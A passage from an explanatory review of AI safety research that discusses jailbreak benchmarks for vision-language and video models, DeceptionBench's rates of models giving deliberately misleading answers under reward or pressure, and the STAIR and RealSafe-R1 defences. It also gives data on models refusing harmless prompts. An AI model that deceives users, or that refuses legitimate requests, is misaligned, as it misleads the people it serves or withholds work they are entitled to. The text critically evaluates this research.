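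The refusal measure is also flawed because its keyword matching counts a privacy warning as a refusal. A model could warn the user, print the password and still pass. Checking whether the reply contains the password would have been more exact. Every prompt in this task calls for a refusal, so a model that refused everything would score 100.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on images erodes the safety alignment of the underlying language model. They compare two systems built on Llama 2, an aligned language model. MiniGPT-4 keeps Llama 2 frozen, while mPLUG-Owl2's developers trained the language model further. Jailbreaks written into pictures succeeded 34.5 per cent of the time against mPLUG-Owl2 and 1.5 per cent against MiniGPT-4, although mPLUG-Owl2 was almost twice as good at identifying risks in pictures. The two systems differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment.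 Freezing the language model also doesn't fully protect it, since MiniGPT-4's refusals in the password task still fell from 100 to 24 per cent.

The robustness tasks show, as ARES did, that a model's measured robustness depends on the attack. Transfer attacks cut most models' accuracy at describing simple objects from over 90 per cent to below 20. CogVLM and InternVL-Chat, two open models with unusual vision encoders, held up much better, but that advantage can disappear once an attacker adds those encoders to the surrogate models used to craft the attack. Their good scores reflected the attacker's choice of surrogates more than the models' robustness.

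All these results concern models from 2024 or earlier. MultiTrust-X came out in August 2025, but the newest commercial models it tests, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also date from 2024, so its rankings are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. The Zurich attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are better evidence, though they cover only a small part of what MultiTrust tests.

### Unsafe video and the appearance of safety

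*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; Dong was the corresponding author) tested the safety of text-to-video models. The benchmark has 4,400 prompts in 12 categories, from violence to copyright. More than half come from real users, and GPT-4 or jailbreak methods produced the rest. GPT-4 judged one frame per second of each video, and 60 volunteers watched the full videos.

The volunteers judged an average of 41 per cent of Gen2's videos unsafe, 47 per cent of Stable Video Diffusion's, 52 per cent of Open-Sora's and 59 per cent of Pika's. GPT-4's averages were fairly similar, but its highest was for Open-Sora rather than Pika. The volunteers and GPT-4 disagreed most about disturbing content, which the volunteers found in 98 per cent of Pika's videos for that category and GPT-4 found in 73 per cent.

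One category, temporal risk, covers videos whose frames are harmless individually but harmful in sequence, such as a billboard that spells out an obscenity in two halves. Pika produced such videos for 91 per cent of the prompts, and the other three models for less than 5 per cent. Miao and colleagues attribute the gap to ability, since the other models could not produce the sequence. They expect risks to grow as generators improve unless developers deal with them directly. Four models are too few to establish a general trade-off between ability and safety, but the result shows that a model can have a low rate of unsafe output because it lacks the ability to produce it.

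The models are from 2024 or earlier, and the study did not include OpenAI's Sora, which was not publicly available. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) has since tested five models that take both an image and text as input, using 392 image-text pairs.

### Deception without an attacker

*DeceptionBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which Dong co-wrote with five others, defines deception as intentionally producing misleading output to achieve an objective. A deceptive model has the right information but gives a misleading answer anyway, whereas in the adversarial attacks described earlier, the model gets something wrong because someone has tampered with the input.

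The benchmark has 150 scenarios from business, healthcare, education, social life and entertainment. In one, a salesperson has to decide whether to hide a product's defect. The model either plays a character with its own interests or assists a user, and has to write down a "thought" as well as a reply. GPT-4o labels each as honest or deceptive. In some versions the prompt adds a reward or a threat. In the most demanding version, a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until the first one deceives or reaches a limit. The table gives the percentage of deceptive replies for four of the 14 models:

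| Model | Neutral | One threat | Repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 31.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 31.3 | 41.0 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.7 | 63.0 | 91.3 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that sustained pressure amplifies deception, but part of the rise may come from repeated attempts alone. If Qwen had a 41 per cent chance of deceiving on each independent attempt, it would deceive at least once in four attempts 88 per cent of the time, even with no build-up of pressure. Real attempts at one scenario aren't independent, but the benchmark would still need a fixed number of repeats without added pressure to separate the two effects.

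They also report a "critical gap" between honest thoughts and deceptive replies, but in their own figures the gap is at most four percentage points for any model in any condition, and usually less than two. The text in the "thought" box is also model output and may not reflect how the model arrived at the reply.

The four reasoning models deceived in 51 to 73 per cent of neutral cases, a higher rate than nearly all the other models. This is some evidence against the view that reasoning makes models safer, although Dong's own method, STAIR, trains models to reason specifically about risk.

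#### Role-play or deception?

More fundamentally, DeceptionBench may not measure deception at all. If a researcher tells a model to play a salesperson who wants to close a deal, a false claim about the product may just be part of the role. In *Position*, a paper from ETH Zurich, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that such role-play blurs the line between deceiving and following instructions. They also found that 27 of the benchmark's 150 scenarios lacked facts that a judge would need to tell whether the reply was false. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority view of human annotators in 97.1 per cent of a sample, but GPT-4o and the annotators could both be mistaking role-play for deception.

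Claude's near-zero rates are open to the same doubt. Huang and colleagues credit the Claude models with recognising role-play and rejecting the motive for deception. This is good behaviour in the test, but may not predict what a model would do in a situation it didn't recognise. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, avoid the problem by looking for deception on harmless prompts that give the model no reason to lie. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) stays closer to the original design, with 720 software development cases under neutral, reward and pressure conditions.

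DeceptionBench shows that many models from 2025 and earlier would mislead people when a scenario gave them a motive. It only weakly supports the possibility Dong raised in 2026 that deception might be an early sign of losing control, because the researchers supplied the goal.

### Can anyone measure robustness in a language model?

*Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey of large-model safety by Xingjun Ma and several dozen co-authors, lists evaluation among the field's open problems. Dong is one of the co-authors, but the survey isn't a statement of his personal opinion. Ma and colleagues argue that attack success rate alone is too narrow a measure and that fixed tests can give a false sense of security, so they want broader evaluations that include active attacks. By that standard, the fixed prompts of MultiTrust and T2VSafetyBench are not enough on their own.

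Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr go further in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025). They point out that a decade of research made slow progress even on small perturbations to images, where the attacker had a clear goal and could change the image only within a fixed limit. With language models, the attacker may write almost anything, people disagree about what counts as harmful, and automatic attacks on text are often weaker than attacks by a skilled person. For these reasons, a failed attack is poor evidence that a model is safe.

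This objection mostly doesn't apply to ARES, but only because ARES deals with the older, clearer problem. It has exact rules for success, and its full-access attacks adapt to defences that hide or randomise the gradient. Parts of MultiTrust also meet the demand for a clear definition. Whether a caption names the main object is a yes-or-no question, and so is whether a reply contains the password, although the group chose to count refusals instead for the latter.

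Scores for jailbreaks, toxicity, unsafe video and deception all depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a failure. Agreement between GPT-4 and human graders makes those scores more consistent, but it doesn't show that their standard is the right one. When Gupta and colleagues, who include Tramèr, rescored identical replies from a different kind of safety experiment, the share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent depending on the judge and the treatment of borderline scores. A difference of a few points between two models on such a test may therefore mean nothing.

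The later benchmarks also largely abandon the best feature of ARES, its curve of accuracy against attack effort. MultiTrust and T2VSafetyBench mostly give one score per task, without showing how it changes as an attacker tries harder. Some of the jailbreak prompts in T2VSafetyBench worked less well on Open-Sora because they contain gibberish it could not interpret, and an attacker who adapted to Open-Sora would have written different prompts. DeceptionBench adapts its prompts but reports only the final rate, not how many attempts each model withstood. The UK AI Security Institute's measurements of how long an expert needs to jailbreak a model are rough, but they are closer to the ARES curve than the results of any of these three benchmarks.

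## Experiments in making models safer

To protect models from altered images, Dong's group favours cleaning the image before the model processes it. Its defence against harmful text requests, called STAIR, trains the model to reason about risk before answering. In the group's own tests, STAIR makes models much harder to jailbreak without making them less useful. Later work by others suggests that part of this kind of gain can come from models refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

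### The case against adversarial training

At the end of the Bard study, Dong and colleagues argued that adversarial training suits large models badly, though it is arguably the most effective defence known for protecting a chatbot from altered images. It tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. It also often takes about ten times as long as normal training, because the developer has to attack the model at every step and train on the result. With a ten-step attack, each update needs eleven gradient calculations instead of one. A model trained to resist one kind of attack may also not resist others. For example, a model that resists small changes to any pixel can still fail if the attacker is limited only in the total change to the picture and so can alter a few pixels a lot.

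The compute needed for adversarial training is a weaker objection than it seems, because a developer can train the vision encoder alone, which is usually far smaller than the language model. McDonald and colleagues showed in their LLaVA comparison that this helps.

Dong and his co-authors preferred to clean the image, an idea close to the filter his team trained for the 2017 competition. They suggested using a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture by gradually removing the noise. In the usual version, the defender adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove both. The filter can be placed in front of any chatbot without retraining it, but it slows every upload and may remove fine detail that the user wanted to ask about.

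The group also built classifiers out of diffusion models. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2024), Huanran Chen, Dong and their co-authors added noise to a picture and had the model remove it once for each possible label. The classifier then chose the label that gave the best restoration. On CIFAR-10, it got about three-quarters of images right when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, a few points better than the best adversarially trained models of the time. A second paper that year proved robustness guarantees for classifiers of this type. The method doesn't transfer directly to chatbots because it has to try every label, and a chatbot describing a photograph has no fixed list like CIFAR-10's ten labels.

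### STAIR: reasoning before refusing

Cleaning an image does not protect against a harmful request in plain words. Most safety alignment handles those requests by training the model to refuse immediately. In his April 2025 talk in Singapore, Dong compared this approach to System 1 thinking, psychologists' name for fast, instinctive judgement. He said the approach is vulnerable to jailbreaks and trades performance for safety. Jailbreaks probably work because the training mainly affects the first few words of the reply. If a disguised request gets the model past the point where it would normally say "sorry", the model tends to comply.

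STAIR, which Dong and nine co-authors published at ICML 2025, is meant to replace the instinct with slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. The group applied it to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct.

#### Structured reasoning

The group first taught the model a format by training it to imitate step-by-step answers that GPT-4o wrote to almost 20,000 prompts, about half of them harmful and half ordinary. Each answer opens with an analysis of the problem, continues through titled reasoning steps and ends with a marked final answer, which is a short refusal if the request is harmful.

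#### Tree search with two rewards

The model then learns from its own output. For each prompt, it builds a tree of possible reasoning steps, with four alternatives at each branching point, and follows branches to a final answer. The search favors steps that have led to good answers but also tries steps it has rarely explored.

The model rates each final answer for helpfulness, H, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1, and labels it safe (S = 1) or unsafe (S = −1). The reward combines the two:

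R = S · H + 2S

A safe answer therefore scores H + 2, between 1 and 3, and an unsafe one scores −H − 2, between −3 and −1. Any safe answer scores higher than any unsafe one, and an unsafe answer scores lower the more useful it is, because better instructions for a crime do more harm.

Suppose a user asks how a character in a novel would break into a neighbour's email account. The model considers two reasoning steps and samples two final answers from each:

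| Reasoning step | Final answer | H | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "This is fiction, so make it accurate" | Working instructions | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| A | Refusal | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B: "The instructions would work outside the novel too" | Refusal | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | A tense scene with no usable details | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Step A averages −0.75 and step B averages 2, so the search favors B. On helpfulness alone, A would have scored higher, with 0.25 to B's 0.

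The group collected pairs like this one, keeping only those in which one step was clearly better than the other and also good in itself. It then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to make the better step more likely relative to the worse one. It ran the search and the training three times, so that each round started from a better model.

A weakness of this design is that the model grades its own answers. If it wrongly labels a very helpful answer to an innocent question as unsafe, that answer scores −3 while a useless refusal scores 1, so the training teaches it to refuse.

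#### Search at answer time

The search trees also provide data for a separate model that scores unfinished reasoning. STAIR can use these scores to choose the best of several candidates for each reply, either by comparing complete answers or by dropping weak candidates after each step (beam search). This takes several times as much computing as generating a single answer.

### What STAIR achieved

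The main safety test was StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that the group disguised with two known jailbreak methods. A score of 1 is best. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. These are the results for Llama:

| Method | StrongREJECT | Harmful WildChat prompts refused | AlpacaEval wins | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
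| Original model | 0.41 | 47.9% | 25.6% | 85.6% |
| Prompted to reason | 0.38 | 50.2% | 22.0% | 87.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.47 | 50.7% | 9.2% | 72.0% |
| DPO on whole answers | 0.51 | 54.8% | 15.3% | 84.2% |
| SACPO (DPO in two steps, to balance safety and helpfulness) | 0.73 | 58.5% | 20.4% | 86.5% |
| Self-Rewarding (DPO on the model's own ratings) | 0.46 | 49.8% | 26.4% | 88.1% |
| STAIR, format training only | 0.65 | 50.7% | 31.2% | 86.1% |
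| STAIR after three rounds | 0.88 | 69.9% | 38.7% | 87.6% |

In the middle rows, ordinary fine-tuning and DPO made the model somewhat safer but much less useful, which is the trade-off Dong describes. STAIR improved both safety and usefulness. On Qwen, it raised the StrongREJECT score from 0.38 to 0.85. Prompting Llama to reason did not make it safer, so the benefit comes from training the model to reason about risk. Repeating the training also matters, since a single round on all the prompts reached only 0.73.

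With beam search, Llama's score rose to 0.939, compared with 0.936 for Claude 3.5 and 0.377 for GPT-4o. The paper describes this as surpassing Claude, but a gap of 0.003 on a few hundred prompts is too small to show that. In his talk, Dong called the two "comparable", which is fair for this one test. The result is still impressive for a model with 8 billion parameters.

The main results give refusal rates only for harmful prompts, so they don't directly measure over-refusal. A model could score well by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. The AlpacaEval gains make blanket refusal unlikely, but the results on InfoFlow, which tests privacy awareness, give some cause for concern. Llama's score peaked at 0.80 after the first round and fell to 0.74 by the third, while Qwen's fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in the last round. Dong and his co-authors attribute SACPO's much larger drop on InfoFlow to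 refusals of harmless privacy questions, and the models trained with STAIR may have begun to refuse such questions too.

### RealSafe-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, along with smaller "distilled" models that it had trained on R1's output. Dong's group modified the distilled models to make them safer and published the modified versions as RealSafe-R1.

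Dong said in the talk that RealSafe-R1 was based on the STAIR framework, but *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much simpler method, with no tree search or preference pairs. The group had noticed that R1 often mentions a risk in its reasoning and then helps anyway, so they gave R1 harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse if it found a clear risk. They kept 15,000 responses that refused, 10,000 to direct requests and 5,000 to jailbreaks, and fine-tuned the smaller models on them.

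The table compares DeepSeek's distilled models with the RealSafe versions. The StrongREJECT figures here measure harm under one of the jailbreak methods, so lower is better. The reasoning column averages the published scores on two mathematics tests, a science test and a programming test. XSTest's safe prompts are harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

| Size (parameters) | StrongREJECT harm | Reasoning | Safe XSTest prompts fully refused |
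|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.48 → 0.02 | 40.8 → 38.8 | 18.0% → 72.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.61 → 0.11 | 59.5 → 58.5 | 8.4% → 88.8% |
| 8 billion | 0.71 → 0.25 | 55.4 → 54.6 | 6.8% → 35.6% |
| 14 billion | 0.72 → 0.15 | 68.0 → 69.1 | 4.8% → 23.6% |
| 32 billion | 0.73 → 0.27 | 71.0 → 69.9 | 4.8% → 18.8% |

The results mostly support the claim that the models keep their reasoning ability. The losses are a point or two, although the programming score fell at every model size. Zhang and colleagues report slightly higher overall averages for most sizes because the averages include TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which all five models improved.

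They also describe "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs", which is hard to reconcile with the last column. The 7-billion model refused 98 per cent of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 89 per cent of its safe ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Even the largest model refused to say how best to "execute a risky plan". Most everyday questions don't contain alarming words, so these rates overstate how often a typical user would be refused.

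Dong conceded in the talk that RealSafe-R1 had introduced over-refusal "in some conversational scenarios". Zhang and colleagues suggested that a lack of harmless requests in the training data may be the cause, and planned to address this in later work. This is very plausible, since all 15,000 examples ended in a refusal.

#### Why align an open model?

Dong argued that open models are important for the field and need safety alignment. DeepSeek's own assessment supports this. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company rates R1's inherent safety as moderate, about the level of GPT-4o, and higher when its risk control system is running. People who download the model and run it themselves have to supply their own controls, so its safety needs to come mostly from training.

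The company also warns that further fine-tuning can undo a public model's protections. Alignment like RealSafe's can therefore protect ordinary users and businesses that build on an open model, but it won't stop someone determined and able to retrain it.

### Does reasoning make alignment robust?

Strong reasoning alone doesn't make a model safe. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general model. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models and found reasoning models among both the safest and the least safe. The three safest were all reasoning models, but DeepSeek's distilled models were consistently less safe than the models they were built from. Li and colleagues credit reasoning with a large benefit, but the companies behind the safest models may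 also have invested more in safety. Gemma-3-27B, which isn't a reasoning model, was among the five safest.

Dong proposes training models to reason about safety. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six ordinary models on the safety reasoning of seven stronger ones. The trained models still gave some unsafe answers, which resembled those the original models would have given. In many of these cases, most of eight sampled answers to the same request were safe. This training therefore seems to make unsafe answers less likely without removing the old behaviour, and an attacker who can ask repeatedly may eventually get one. Choosing among several answers, as STAIR does in its final stage, should also help. Pathmanathan and Huang's own selection method cut attack success by about 30 per cent on average.

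#### When does the model decide?

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, question whether models deliberate about safety at all. They used a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, based on its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Across four open reasoning models, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 76 to 88 per cent. When the researchers kept the first fifth of the reasoning and regenerated the rest, the outcome rarely changed. The reasoning often switched between judging a request harmful and judging it acceptable, but 71 to 92 per cent of these switches had no measurable effect on the answer.

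Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, seem to have found the opposite. In poorly aligned models, their classifier detected a strong intention to refuse throughout the reasoning until the last few tokens before the answer, when it dropped sharply. But they trained the classifier on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so it may partly detect that a request is harmful, whether or not the model will refuse. If so, the two studies are compatible, because a model can represent a request as harmful throughout its reasoning and still have been likely to comply from the start.

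Neither study rules out that training could make the reasoning affect the answer. However, Ri and colleagues also trained their four models with STAIR and found fewer of the swings that affect the answer. If this holds generally, STAIR may work for reasons other than the System 2 thinking that Dong credits.

#### STAIR on other models

The same experiment is the most serious challenge to STAIR's results. These are the shares of prompts that three of the models refused before and after STAIR training, with the harmful shares calculated from the published compliance rates:

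| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% → 46.2% | 6.0% → 45.3% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% → 52.5% | 38.5% → 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5% → 73.6% | 44.9% → 68.6% |

After training, Qwen3 refused harmful and harmless prompts at almost the same rate. Phi-4 hardly changed, and GPT-OSS didn't improve but refused more harmless requests. The fourth model, Olmo-3, also refused more harmless prompts, up from 21.2 to 38.3 per cent. The five other training methods in the study also failed to reliably improve both the refusal of harmful prompts and the acceptance of harmless ones.

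Ri and colleagues' results suggest that STAIR's favourable balance depends on the starting model, and that anyone using it should measure over-refusal directly. They don't overturn the original results, since Dong's group designed STAIR for models that had not yet learned to reason, while Ri and colleagues applied it to models that had and chose unusually hard harmful prompts. Dong still called STAIR very effective against the alignment tax in his interview the following month.

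#### Harm that builds up over a conversation

STAIR's tests mostly put the whole harmful request in a single prompt, but an attacker can also spread it over several innocent-looking turns. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) compared their defence with six others, including STAIR, on seven attacks of this kind. The best of the six let through 31.4 per cent of attacks on average, so STAIR let through at least that share. TRACE let through 14.5 per cent, but it had been trained on conversations from five of the seven attacks.

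Miah and colleagues think reasoning defences such as STAIR settle too early on one interpretation of a request. TRACE has the model write out and score both an innocent and a malicious interpretation before it decides. This addition seems sensible, since a novelist and a thief may ask the same first question.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) covers two other safety-trained versions of a distilled R1 model, made with methods from the same family as STAIR and RealSafe-R1. Both refused every harmful request that was stated directly in the text, but were less reliable when they had to infer the request from fragments.

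#### Keeping the idea and changing the training

In *SAVeR2*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) list STAIR and RealSafe-R1 among methods that rely too much on specially constructed safety reasoning. They say such methods generalise poorly to new attacks and weaken reasoning ability. They still train models to think about risk, but they also reward safe, constructive advice given alongside a refusal. Their training includes harmless requests and general reasoning problems, which RealSafe-R1's training lacked.

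Sun and colleagues aim to reduce the alignment tax by adjusting gradients during training. At each step, one gradient gives the direction that improves safety and another the direction that improves reasoning. If the two conflict, the method removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning. For example, if the safety direction is (2, −1) and the reasoning direction is (0, 1), the −1 would undo progress on reasoning, so the method changes the safety direction to (2, 0). The protection is approximate because it assumes small steps, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data. Sun and colleagues report better safety and much less over-refusal than earlier methods, with no loss of general reasoning, on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.
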